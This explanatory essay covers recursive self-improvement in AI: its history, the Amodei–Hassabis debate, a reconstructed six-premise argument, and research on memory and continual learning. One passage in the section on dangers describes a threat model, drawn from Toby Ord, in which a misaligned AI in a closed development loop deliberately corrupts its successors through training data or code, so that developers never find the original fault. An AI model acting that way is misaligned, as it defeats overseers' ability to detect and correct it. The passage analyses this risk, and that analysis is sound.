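# Recursive self-improvement in AI: could advances in memory and world models compound into consistent general intelligence?

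## What memory, world models and self-improvement mean in AI

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI, and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. The idea dates from the 1960s, but it has become a practical matter because AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones. Some researchers expect that a few breakthroughs, mainly in how AI systems remember and how they predict the behaviour of the world, would start this process and give AI the consistent, reliable competence it still lacks. Judging that expectation requires some knowledge of how current systems work and care with the word "self-improvement", which people use for at least four different things.

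### How a present AI system works

Most leading AI systems are built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text (and often images or sound) and produces text. A neural network is a very long calculation. Its weights are the numbers that determine how the calculation goes, and a large model has many billions of them.

Developers set the weights in stages. During pretraining, the network receives a passage from an enormous body of text and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. A training program compares this prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. After trillions of predictions, the network can continue almost any sort of text. Most of these networks use the transformer, a design that appeared in 2017. Researchers then found that larger models with more training data reliably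 do better, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

A network fresh from pretraining continues text well but follows instructions badly, so developers train it further. People compare its answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Developers used this method to make ChatGPT. More recently they have added reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can easily check, such as writing code that has to pass tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, the program marks each attempt, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. Trained this way, OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 learned to work through problems in written steps, abandon approaches that fail and check their own results, although nobody had programmed them to. The *International AI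 Safety Report 2026* found that progress increasingly comes from this later training and from letting models use more computing power while they produce an answer.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Information specific to one user or job has to reach the model through its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, which includes the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. If a model spends an hour working out the quirks of a company's database, it will start the next session without that knowledge unless a record was saved outside the weights.

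That something is the harness, the software around the model. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, count among its parts the standing instructions, the tools, the stores of notes and skills, and the rules for when to stop. A model that runs inside a harness and works toward a goal over many steps is an agent. Given a faulty program, for instance, an agent reads the file, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write version *k* of an agent as

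A(k) = (M(k), H(k); E(k))

where M is the model, H the harness and E the environment in which the two operate. The notation is useful because an agent can get better through a change to any of the three. A new skill in the harness requires no training at all, and people can read it. A change to the weights can reach everything the model does, and is much harder to inspect.

### General intelligence, memory, world models and consistency

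Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI with the breadth of human ability. Researchers agree on little beyond that. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), uses the term for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and reserves "superintelligence" for one that outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every field. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts existing definitions into four families, based on the number of tasks a system can do, how well it transfers learning from one task to another, a list of required abilities, or a single mechanism behind all those abilities. None is a satisfactory test by itself. For example, a count of tasks leaves out the resources each one required, and a definition based on transfer does not explain how the learning works.

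The choice matters for any claim that AGI is near. A system might have the breadth to answer exam questions in every subject and still fail to learn an unfamiliar job from a week of practice. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things from the start, because current models already are, despite lacking generality.

In this debate, memory means retaining what was learned from experience and using it later. For example, a new shop worker who learns in the first week that the back door sticks will still know it months later. Present models retain a great deal from their training text but are weak at adding to it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores the models of that time near zero on storing new long-term memories, and treats their very long context windows as a way of compensating for this weakness. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning.

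A world model is a representation that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action. For example, a person who sees a cat walking along a shelf toward a vase can predict that the cat will knock it over, and move the vase first. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) distinguish two uses for such predictions. A robot can use them to plan its next movement, or its training procedure can use them to generate imagined experience to train on.

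Consistency means performing at the same level across domains, repeated attempts and small changes in a task. A bookkeeper who can add up one page of receipts can also add up the next, even if the receipts are in a different order. AI systems often lack this consistency, and people usually call their mix of great strengths and odd weaknesses "jagged".

### Where the idea of recursive self-improvement comes from

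I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the argument for recursive self-improvement its classic form. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". He also connected self-improvement to memory, holding that such a machine would have to embody both memory and meaning.

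Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything, whereas present systems do so only at some tasks. It also doesn't specify how much better each new machine would be or how long it would take to build. If each step were smaller or slower than the last, the series could level off, so Good's premises don't establish that the explosion would "unquestionably" come. The mathematician John von Neumann had already allowed for both outcomes in his work on machines that build machines, which began in the late 1940s. He supposed that machines below some critical level of complexity build machines simpler than themselves, but that above it the process can become explosive. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) returns to this work.

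The phrase "recursive self-improvement" goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, who used it from 2001 to mean improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the idea with two requests to an imaginary, very capable AI. Asked for a chess program, the AI uses its existing capabilities to write one and does not change itself. But if people ask for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI runs on the old one, it can install the new algorithm in its own code and work on the next problem with a better memory. Yudkowsky wanted to reserve the term for this narrow case rather than extend it to human inventions such as farming.

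The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky at length on the subject, doubted that any single redesign could achieve so much. Hanson (2010) argued in *Is the City-ularity Near?* that cities work well because many details fit together, and that nobody expects a grand theory of cities to make one city suddenly far better than the rest. He thought minds were similar. The disagreement bears on whether it is sensible to wait for "a few breakthroughs".

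Self-improvement in AI now means more than one program rewriting itself. A language model's abilities lie mostly in its weights, billions of numbers that nobody knows how to improve by editing them like lines of code. Better weights come from better training data, better training software and experiments that need large numbers of chips. So in a round of improvement, agents propose changes and write the code, computers run the trials, automated tests score them, and people pick the problems and decide what to adopt. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, already does part of this. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices, an operation that takes up much of the computing time in neural networks.

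Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), defines the term very broadly. His definition covers cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where AI does all of it. It includes both an AI that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system, whether progress explodes, speeds up by some multiple or soon stops. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a gradual transition from chatbots that supplied snippets of code, to agents that edited whole files, to today's agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic gives no date for the last stage, "closing the loop", in which agents could build and train models themselves.

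### Assistance, refinement, retention and recursion

Because the term is used so broadly, it is easy to take evidence for one thing as evidence for another. The most familiar case is AI assistance. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) that one Anthropic engineer had not written a line of code in five months because Claude was writing it. That is a large change in how engineers work, but it doesn't make Claude better at helping unless the code, unlike that for a new billing page, goes into something that improves Claude or its successor.

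Refinement improves a single answer. In a method called Self-Refine, a model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it, perhaps several times. The final draft may be much better than the first, but the model's weights and usually its harness stay the same, so it starts the next task no more capable than before. For Liu and colleagues, saving the revised answer doesn't count as improving the agent unless the revision also changed something the agent will use again.

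With retention, a gain outlasts the task. Han and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to grasp objects. It trains further on its failed attempts, which changes its grasping policy (the rule that turns what it senses into movements), and it then drops fewer objects. An office agent that saves a working script to its harness and runs it the following month retains a gain without any change to its weights.

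Recursion needs a further step. Suppose that the robot's software finds that many failures involve slipping, and that its training data contain hardly any slips. It changes the way it collects practice so as to include more of them, and uses the new procedure in all later training. If later training now brings larger gains than the old procedure would have brought, the system has become better at improving. Han and colleagues express the difference in two equations, which in slightly simplified notation are

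x′ = U(φ, x, D)

φ′ = R(φ, x, D)

The learner, x, is everything the system uses to do its tasks, and D is its experience. The improver, φ, is the set of procedures that select experience, give feedback and decide which changes to keep. The first equation describes how experience is used to make the learner better. Ordinary machine learning involves only this equation, because φ never changes. The second equation describes how experience is used to produce a new improver, φ′, which replaces φ in the first equation on the next round.

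Changing an improver does not necessarily make it better. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) therefore proposes a comparison in which the old and new improvers each train an identical copy of the learner, with the same resources, before the copies are tested independently. If the copies were not identical at the start, a robot that was already good could make its training procedure look good. The paper separates two questions, "Does the system act better?" and "Does the new procedure teach better?" Only a yes to the second is evidence of recursion. The term "recursive self-improvement" is sometimes used more broadly. A scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which Zhang and colleagues adopt, calls it "weak" when systems optimise themselves by a fixed method and "strong" when their ability to improve also grows.

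A component can belong to the learner or to the improver, depending on how it is used. An agent that serves customers might use its memory to store their preferences. If the agent does AI research instead, the same memory system might store which training experiments failed, which helps the agent run better experiments and makes the memory part of the improver. Advances in memory or world models could therefore matter for recursive self-improvement, but a better memory is not enough to show that it is happening.

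Whether a process is recursive does not depend on how much people take part. A laboratory whose staff approve every change could still run a recursive process if each new model makes the next round of research more productive. A fully automatic program that tunes a robot's grip for years would not be recursive if its tuning procedure never changed. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all study improvement against a fixed outside standard, mostly with automatic scoring and a human who audits the results.

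### AI in December 2026

AI systems now produce original results at the frontier of several fields. Genewein and colleagues collect examples, including an AI proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of a fluid under an outside force, can blow up in finite time. AI has also proposed a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum speed-ups, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Agents translated the 500,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language in under two weeks, and found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company adopted as of May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. Talk of recursive self-improvement (RSI) is now routine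 in the industry, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that OpenAI's account of its own research acceleration did not spell out the abbreviation. The same systems are still much better at some tasks than others, and Chen and colleagues say the main part of AI research left to humans is deciding which problems are worth working on.

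## The argument that breakthroughs would compound, premise by premise

No one author makes the whole argument that a few breakthroughs would start recursive self-improvement and lead to consistent general intelligence. Most of its parts come from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind during the first half of 2026. They agree on a lot but differ on whether AI could improve itself before anyone has solved memory and world models.

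### The exchange at Davos

Amodei and Hassabis spoke together in Davos on 20 January 2026, in a session that the World Economic Forum and Digital Watch both transcribed (*The Day After AGI*, 2026). Amodei had earlier predicted that by 2026 or 2027 a model would do everything a human can, at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields. In Davos he thought that prediction would not turn out to be far off. He said developers would make models that are good at coding and AI research, then use them to produce the next generation faster, which creates a loop.

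Amodei guessed that models might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to 12 months. He was unsure how fast the loop would close, because AI can't speed up some parts of it, such as chip manufacturing and model training. Even so, he could easily imagine the process taking a few years and found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

This account does not involve memory or world models. If Amodei is right, a model that forgets everything between sessions could still start the loop, as long as it is good enough at coding and research.

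Hassabis was more cautious and kept to an earlier estimate of a 50% chance that a system with all human cognitive capabilities would exist by the end of the decade. He could see the loop working in coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. But a chemist who designs a compound may not know whether it works until someone makes and tests it. Robotics has a similar problem, because physical hardware limits how fast each trial can go. Hassabis called fully closing the loop "an unknown" and thought that in some domains AI might have to reach AGI first.

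Hassabis also suspected that "one or two missing ingredients" remained, but he was talking about scientific creativity, the ability to come up with a question or theory worth testing, not memory. World models and continual learning came up only at the end of the session, when the moderator asked what would have changed in a year. Amodei said the thing to watch was AI systems building AI systems. Hassabis agreed, and added that researchers would need to crack world models and continual learning if self-improvement didn't "deliver the goods on its own". His answer treats these breakthroughs as a fallback in case self-improvement falls short, not as what starts it.

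### What Hassabis counts as missing

Hassabis gave fuller lists of the gaps in other interviews. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he lists creativity, reasoning, memory, continual learning and consistency as what separates present systems from AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. As an example of poor consistency, he mentions systems that solve very hard Mathematical Olympiad problems but may get elementary mathematics wrong if someone words the question slightly differently. To test creativity, he proposes training a system on nothing later than 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

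When the journalist Alex Kantrowitz raised the same subject in January, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, Hassabis said he expected to need "one or two more big breakthroughs". The candidates were continual learning, better memory, context windows that keep only what is important, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He also thought world models were essential, because a system that can predict what its actions will lead to can plan over long periods. People do this without much effort. For example, a student may spend four years on a degree to have a better job in ten years' time.

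In April, in Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, an interview before company founders, Hassabis explained why a longer context window would not solve the memory problem. Even if a machine stored everything perfectly, it would still have to find the information that matters for a given decision, and that search takes computation. Present systems also keep unimportant and mistaken material. A window of a million tokens (the small pieces into which a model divides its input) holds only about 20 minutes of live video. Hassabis thought it about equally likely that one or two big ideas were still missing or that gradual improvements to existing techniques would be enough.

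A month later Hassabis told The Rundown AI, a newsletter, that four things remained unsolved: world physics, memory, consistency and continual learning. "World physics" is roughly what other researchers call a world model. He told Semafor the same month that an AGI would have to understand the physical world and would almost certainly need to plan in images as well as text.

Hassabis's forecasts changed more over the year than the lists did. In January he put AGI five to ten years away. In May he predicted it for 2030, give or take a year, and by October he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). The French news site partly attributes the change to progress in agents. So the forecast seems to have shortened because AI in general was advancing quickly, not because anyone had solved memory or continual learning.

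### Six premises

Put together, these remarks suggest an argument with six premises. The wording and the order are a reconstruction.

1. Gaps in memory, continual learning, world models and consistency are the main things that separate present AI systems from AGI.
2. People or AI systems can close these gaps.
3. Closing one gap makes the others easier to close, or makes closing them more valuable.
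4. The resulting system is better at AI research, and each round of improvement pays for the next by making it more productive.
5. The system keeps its gains, and they spread from one domain to another until its performance is consistent.
6. No other limit, such as the supply of chips or the time that experiments take, stops the process first.

Hassabis comes closest to holding premise 1, but his list of missing capabilities is longer. It includes creativity and reasoning and, in the Kantrowitz interview, the physical skill that robots lack. Anyone who expects advances in memory and world models to be sufficient must suppose either that creativity would follow from them or that AGI doesn't require it. AI's recent proofs don't remove Hassabis's doubt, which was about whether AI could choose the conjecture, not whether it could prove it. Hassabis also lists consistency as a separate gap, whereas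 in premise 5 it results from closing the others. If consistency needs its own breakthrough, progress on memory won't produce it.

Hassabis is confident that the gaps can be closed but unsure how. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, argues that this confidence is hard to justify because researchers have worked on most of these problems for decades. The post traces hierarchical planning, in which a system breaks a plan into steps and the steps into smaller steps, back to papers from the early 1990s. It also points out that Amodei had predicted that AI would take over 90% of coding by a September that passed without this happening. Amodei was wrong about the date but right about the direction, and the example is less convincing now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code.

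The post's better suggestion is to forecast each gap separately, which its author expects would lengthen most people's timelines. For example, if four gaps remain and each has an independent 80% chance of closing by 2030, the chance that all four close by then is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. But the gaps may well not be independent, because better tools for AI research would help with all of them. If they either all close together or all stay open, the chance is 80%. The likelihood of premise 2 therefore depends partly on whether premises 3 and 4 are true.

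Premise 3 is the least explicit in the sources. Hassabis comes closest when he says that world models would make long-term planning possible, but this links two particular gaps and is not a general rule. The premise also combines the claim that one advance makes another easier to achieve with the claim that it makes the other more useful. A robot with a better memory might collect the experience it needs to learn a better world model, which would make the second advance easier. Or the world model might be just as hard to build, but more useful once the robot can remember where it left things. Only the first effect could speed up research.

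Amodei is the main proponent of premise 4. Hassabis described a weaker version in May, in Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. He said coding agents were making engineers much more productive, which he called "soft self-improvement", but the systems were not yet getting better on their own. He said all the leading labs were working toward the recursive kind. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that by late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

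Kavukcuoglu is in a good position to know, and his remark is evidence that AI now contributes substantially to building its successors. It is weaker evidence that each round of research makes the next one faster. The News International describes AI helping scientists to design, train and debug new models. Such help could make every round twice as fast without making the fifth any faster than the second. More chips or more staff could also shorten the time between releases.

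Amodei seems to assume that gains would spread across domains. At Davos he described a path that began with code and AI research, and he thought it might lead within one or two years to AI that is better than humans at everything. There would have to be some way for improvement in code to carry over to, say, nursing or negotiation. The researcher Tom Davidson proposes one, arguing that AI would invent a better learning algorithm. Hassabis is less sure that the gains would spread, and at Davos he called it an open question how far engineering and mathematics can go toward solving the natural sciences.

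Neither Amodei nor Hassabis holds premise 6 without qualification. Amodei named chips and training time as limits but expected them to delay the process by a few years at most. Hassabis told Y Combinator that the physical production of chips would probably remain a bottleneck for the next few decades, although he was answering a question about whether running AI would ever be free.

The effect of such a limit depends on how much of each round's time it takes up. Suppose a new model takes 12 months, eight for research and coding and four for training. AI that did the research and coding ten times as fast would cut the total to 4.8 months. Even if it did that work instantly, the next model would still take four months, so the loop could run at most three times as fast until somebody shortened the training.

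### Which comes first, the breakthroughs or the loop?

The six premises don't settle the order of events. People might close the gaps first, and the resulting AGI would then start to improve itself. Good's 1965 argument has this form, since it begins with a machine that already surpasses everyone. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) also places recursive self-improvement after AGI, as one of four routes to superintelligence. The others are larger models and more data, new technological paradigms, and better coordination among agents.

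Amodei expects the reverse order, in which present systems, despite their gaps, become good enough at AI research to start the loop, and later generations close the gaps that remain. Hassabis allowed for both orders in his closing answer at Davos. He said self-improvement might be enough, but if it isn't, researchers will have to solve world models and continual learning some other way.

A breakthrough in memory matters more if the gaps have to be closed before the loop can start. People would have to close them without the loop's help, so the timetable would depend on human research into problems that are decades old, and a convincing solution to continual learning would be a sign that the loop was near. If the loop comes first, AI only has to be good at AI research for it to start, and it might produce continual learning later. Someone watching for a memory breakthrough as an early warning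 would then get the warning too late.

Events in 2026 fit Amodei's order better so far. Hassabis was already describing soft self-improvement in the same month that he told The Rundown AI that memory and continual learning were unsolved, so AI was speeding up AI research while those gaps were still open. This does not mean AI will close them. Coding agents do best where they can check their results quickly, and continual learning may be slow to check. To find out whether a system still knows in its sixth month what it learned in its first, researchers may have to run it for six months or find a shorter test they trust.

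A mixture is also possible. People might solve memory with a lot of help from AI, and the improved memory might then let agents run longer research projects, which would help with world models. All six premises matter in this case, and premises 3 and 4 are easiest to confuse here.

### Growing gains without recursion

An agent that plans deliveries for a chain of bakeries has to remember what it learned about each shop on earlier jobs, predict how long each route will take, and make the bookings without errors. Suppose that it succeeds at each of these stages 60% of the time, that the stages are independent, and that the project fails if any stage fails. Engineers then raise the success rate to 95%, one stage at a time.

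| Stages raised to 95% | Chance that the whole project succeeds | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 21.6% | |
| Memory | 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 34.2% | 13 |
| Memory and prediction | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 54.2% | 20 |
| All three | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 85.7% | 32 |

Each repair adds more than the one before, as in the "more valuable" version of premise 3. The gains compound in the sense that each one makes the next one larger. But the process isn't recursive, because the agent plans deliveries and has no part in repairing itself, and the engineers are no faster at the third repair than at the first. The total gain is also bounded, since further work after the three repairs could add at most 14 points.

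The gain from each repair depends on its place in the order, not on which stage it fixes. Repairing memory first adds 13 points, but repairing it last would add 32. Whichever repair comes last may therefore look like the decisive breakthrough, and people could mistake the sudden jump in performance for the start of an intelligence explosion.

A single unrepaired stage can keep the overall success rate low. Suppose the agent must also notice which problem is worth solving, and manages this 10% of the time. It might, perhaps, need to see that the bakeries should merge two of their routes. With this fourth stage, success starts at about 2%, and the same three repairs raise it to less than 9%. If Hassabis is right that creativity is missing too, large advances in memory and world models could still leave the overall result poor.

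Premise 4 therefore doesn't follow from premise 3. It also requires that the improved system does the improving. Suppose that the three stages belong to an AI research project instead of a bakery's deliveries. Raising them from 60% to 95% would yield about four times as many successful projects for the same effort. This would be a large gain, but it could happen only once, since a success rate can't go above 100%. For research to keep accelerating, the extra successes would have to improve something with more room to grow, such as the amount of useful work that AI can do on a given number of chips, and improve it faster than new ideas become harder to find. Ord's mathematics and several economic models address this question.

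### Why the loop could be dangerous

A fourfold increase in the speed of AI research would be serious even if no intelligence explosion followed. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord gives several reasons why recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous.

Recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. AI could help with safety research too, but companies would still need time to deliberate about the findings, and the rest of society would need time to understand the new systems and respond. Suppose a government needs a year to write and pass a law on a new AI ability. If AI progress were four times as fast as it is now, the technology would advance as much during that year as it now does in four.

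Ord's next reason concerns misaligned AI, whose aims differ from those its developers intended. In ordinary development, people build each new model and have a chance to correct the faults of the last one. In a closed loop, one misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all its successors, for instance through the training data or code it writes for them. Developers who relied on those successors to check one another's work might never find the original fault.

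The jumps between releases would also grow. Today, a company that releases a new model every three months adds three months' progress each time. If research ran four times as fast, each release would add what now takes a year. People can now learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do before much stronger ones arrive. Ord thinks society would lose that opportunity if the jumps were larger.

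Leads would widen for the same reason. A rival three months behind would trail by what is a year of progress at today's rate, so recursive self-improvement makes it more likely that one company or country takes everything. That gives each of them a reason to start the loop early and spend less time on checks. Hassabis called this a prisoner's dilemma in a conversation at Stanford (McDowell, 2026). Everybody wants to avoid a catastrophe, but a lab that takes longer to make a system safe loses ground to one that just releases it.

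These dangers do not depend on the whole argument being true. A loop that improved only coding and AI research, and never produced consistent general intelligence, could still widen leads and advance faster than the law can adapt. Ord suggests the dangers might justify restrictions, including a limit on monthly capability gains, compulsory pauses at certain levels, or a ban on some forms of recursive self-improvement. At Davos, Hassabis and Amodei both said they would prefer slower progress. Amodei added that Anthropic could not simply slow down, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement to slow down together would be very hard to enforce.

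## Memory: what learning from experience would add

AI agents can already carry some lessons from one job to the next, in notes and scripts stored outside their weights. People who call memory a missing breakthrough disagree about whether such notes are enough or whether the model itself has to change. The answer affects premise 2, that people or AI can close the gaps, and premise 4, that the resulting system would be better at AI research.

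### What changes when a system learns

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, describe learning from experience with one equation:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and s for the state the system keeps outside them, such as its current context, notes and skills. At step n, the system learns from the experience e, which consists of records of what it did, the results, and any feedback. The procedure U turns the old weights, old state and new experience into new weights and a new state. It corresponds to the improver φ in Han and colleagues' equations for robots. The process counts as continual learning only if the updates improve later work and preserve what the system could already do.

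Suppose an agent enters a building firm's invoices into the firm's accounts. One supplier, a timber yard, quotes totals that already include tax. The agent adds the tax again, and the bookkeeper corrects it.

If the correction stays only in the context window, the agent gets the timber yard's other invoices right for the rest of the session. Part of s has changed, but only until the harness clears the context, which a longer window would delay but not prevent.

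The harness could instead save a note that the timber yard's totals include tax, or a short script that checks for this. That part of s carries over to the next month. The model itself does not change, so a fresh copy without the note would make the same mistake.

Learning in the weights changes the model's parameters, θ. The firm might train the model on a year of corrected invoices. The model might then recognise tax-inclusive totals even from suppliers that aren't mentioned in any note, though nobody could point to where the lesson is stored.

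So far the agent has learned about invoices without becoming a better learner. Suppose it reviews its records and finds that it writes notes only after the bookkeeper complains. It then adds a standing instruction to compare every total with the bank payment and write a note whenever the two differ. The instruction is part of s, but it changes U because it alters how the agent turns next month's experience into notes. If the agent now picks up lessons that the old procedure would have missed, the process is recursive.

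### How notes and skills fail

A stored lesson is useful only if the system keeps it, finds it at the right moment, acts on it and does better as a result. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) treats these as four separate tests, because a system can pass one and fail the next.

A long context keeps everything until the window is full, but a model's performance can drop sharply as the text gets longer, and it also depends on where the relevant passage appears. When the window fills up, the harness typically replaces older material with a summary, and the agent loses whatever the summary leaves out.

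Retrieval keeps the material outside the context window. The harness stores each note as a separate entry. When a request comes in, a search program ranks the entries by how well they match it and copies the top few into the context, where the model reads them like any other text. The invoice agent might miss the right note about the timber yard because 40 newer notes about timber rank higher. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this "functional forgetting". Entries also go out of date. If the timber yard starts quoting prices without tax, the store may hold two contradictory notes, and the agent may retrieve the outdated one.

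Many of these notes come from reflection. After a failure, the model reads the record of its attempt, writes a diagnosis of what went wrong and stores it for next time. The diagnosis is the weak step. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted a known fault in one of three parts of an agent's memory system and asked a model to identify the faulty part. Always giving the same answer would have scored 33%. The model scored 13% when given only the task's outcome, 37% when given the full transcript, and 65% when also given a detailed log of what the memory system had done at each step.

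A skill library stores procedures, often with working code. The difficulty is using them at the right time. Yu and colleagues tested a customer-service agent with a library of ten skills. Without any skills, the agent completed 82% of its tasks. When the skills stayed in its context throughout and the model decided when to use them, completion fell to 66%. When the harness instead supplied a skill just as the agent was about to take the relevant action, completion was 84%.

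A wrong lesson can be worse than a missing one, because the agent keeps applying it. The invoice agent might conclude from the timber yard that all suppliers include tax, and start processing the other suppliers' invoices incorrectly. *GUARD* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of damage in agents that edit their own instructions. A rule written for recent failures may be so broad that it breaks tasks that already worked. New rules can also overwrite older skills when the work changes, while outdated rules pile up.

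The researchers ran several such agents on streams of tasks that changed without warning, for example from calling software tools to querying databases. An agent that never learned averaged 69.9%. One self-editing method did worse, ending at 67.9%, and in one of the four streams it lost 20 points on tasks it had practised earlier. GUARD, the researchers' own system, writes a checklist for each task and accepts an edit only if the improvements outweigh the damage. It reached 73.2% and forgot nothing it had learned in earlier stages.

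In a separate test on workplace software, GUARD scored 66.5%, barely above the 65.8% of an agent that learned nothing. Without the step that rejects bad edits, it scored 56.1%, so in this test the step helped almost entirely by preventing harm.

### Learning in the weights

A model uses a lesson stored in its weights automatically, without having to search for it. But all the model's abilities depend on the same weights, so training that improves one can damage another. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting, and have known about it since 1989.

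A network with two weights, p and q, shows how training on a new task can harm performance on an old one. The network multiplies its first input by p and its second by q, then adds the results. The old task requires the output 2 for the inputs (1, 1), which the network produces with p = 1 and q = 1. The new task requires the output 2 for the inputs (1, 0), but the network outputs 1. Training on the new task alone raises p to 2 and leaves q at 1, because q is multiplied by zero. The network now solves the new task, but its output on the old one has risen from 2 to 3.

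The network could have learned both tasks, since p = 2 and q = 0 solves both. Training on a mixture of the two finds that solution, but training on the new task alone doesn't, because nothing in the new data penalises mistakes on the old task.

Developers use the same remedy in large models when they mix old data into new training. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, describes another common method, low-rank adaptation, in which developers freeze the original weights and train a small additional set. The article compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair guide.

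Mixing in old data is practical for a company that trains a model every few months. It is less practical for an agent that has to learn from each day's work, because every lesson would require a store of old examples and extra computation. A company can delete a bad note, but a bad lesson in the weights is harder to remove because it is spread across many numbers that the model also uses for other things. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that repeated updates can turn passing feedback, or a model's own errors, into lasting behaviour.

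In test-time training, part of a network trains while people are using it. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains two such designs from Google. One of them, Titans, adds a small memory network to the main model. As text comes in, the memory network predicts certain internal representations of the text from others. A large error means the text is surprising, and a small training step then adjusts the memory network's weights to reduce the error. Older material gradually fades from the memory network. The main model's weights stay fixed, and it retrieves earlier material from the memory network when needed.

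The second design, Hope, updates different parts of the network at different speeds. This roughly parallels the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex changes slowly. In one experiment, models had to learn to translate two languages with few written sources, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model, which learned them from text in its context, largely forgot the first language when given the second. A version with three speeds of updating scored nearly as well as if it had learned only the first.

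That is a real gain in retention, though at a small scale. The largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, while estimates for Google's Gemini 3 Pro are around a trillion. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Liu thinks a full solution would also have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

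Cost is another obstacle. AI companies save a lot of computation by serving many users at once with the same weights. If each customer's copy learned different things, the companies would lose much of that saving.

### What the Continual Learning Exam measures

Zhao and colleagues' October 2026 exam tests whether agents can build on experience in realistic office work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each a sequence of five assignments from a single job. In one task, a chip team is using an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists the later bug fixes that affect the team's chip. It then uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares the result for a security review, and writes up the faults for customers.

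An agent must satisfy every item on a level's checklist to reach the next level. The checklists have 27 items on average and get longer at higher levels.

The exam tested seventeen combinations of model and harness. The models' weights stayed frozen, but the agents could carry notes and skills from one task to the next. In the first trial, they had one attempt at each level. In the second, an agent that failed was told which category of requirements it had missed and could try once more. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 42.2% of levels in the first trial and 47.7% in the second. It also finished 23.3% of the ladders in the second trial. Across all 17 combinations, the second trial added a median of 5.3 percentage points.

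These numbers don't necessarily measure learning, because an agent that learns nothing could get almost the same results as the best system. If it had a 75% chance of passing any level it reached, it would finish 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of the ladders. It would pass about 46% of all levels, because levels that an agent never reaches count as failures.

The best system may still have learned something despite its steady pass rate, because later levels have longer checklists. But agents tend to drop out of the hardest ladders early, which makes the remaining ones easier on average, and the totals don't separate these two effects.

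The 5.3-point gain has a similar problem because it combines the benefits of feedback and a second attempt, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the comparison that would isolate the effect of memory, in which the same agent takes the exam with its notes wiped before every task, but they did not run it.

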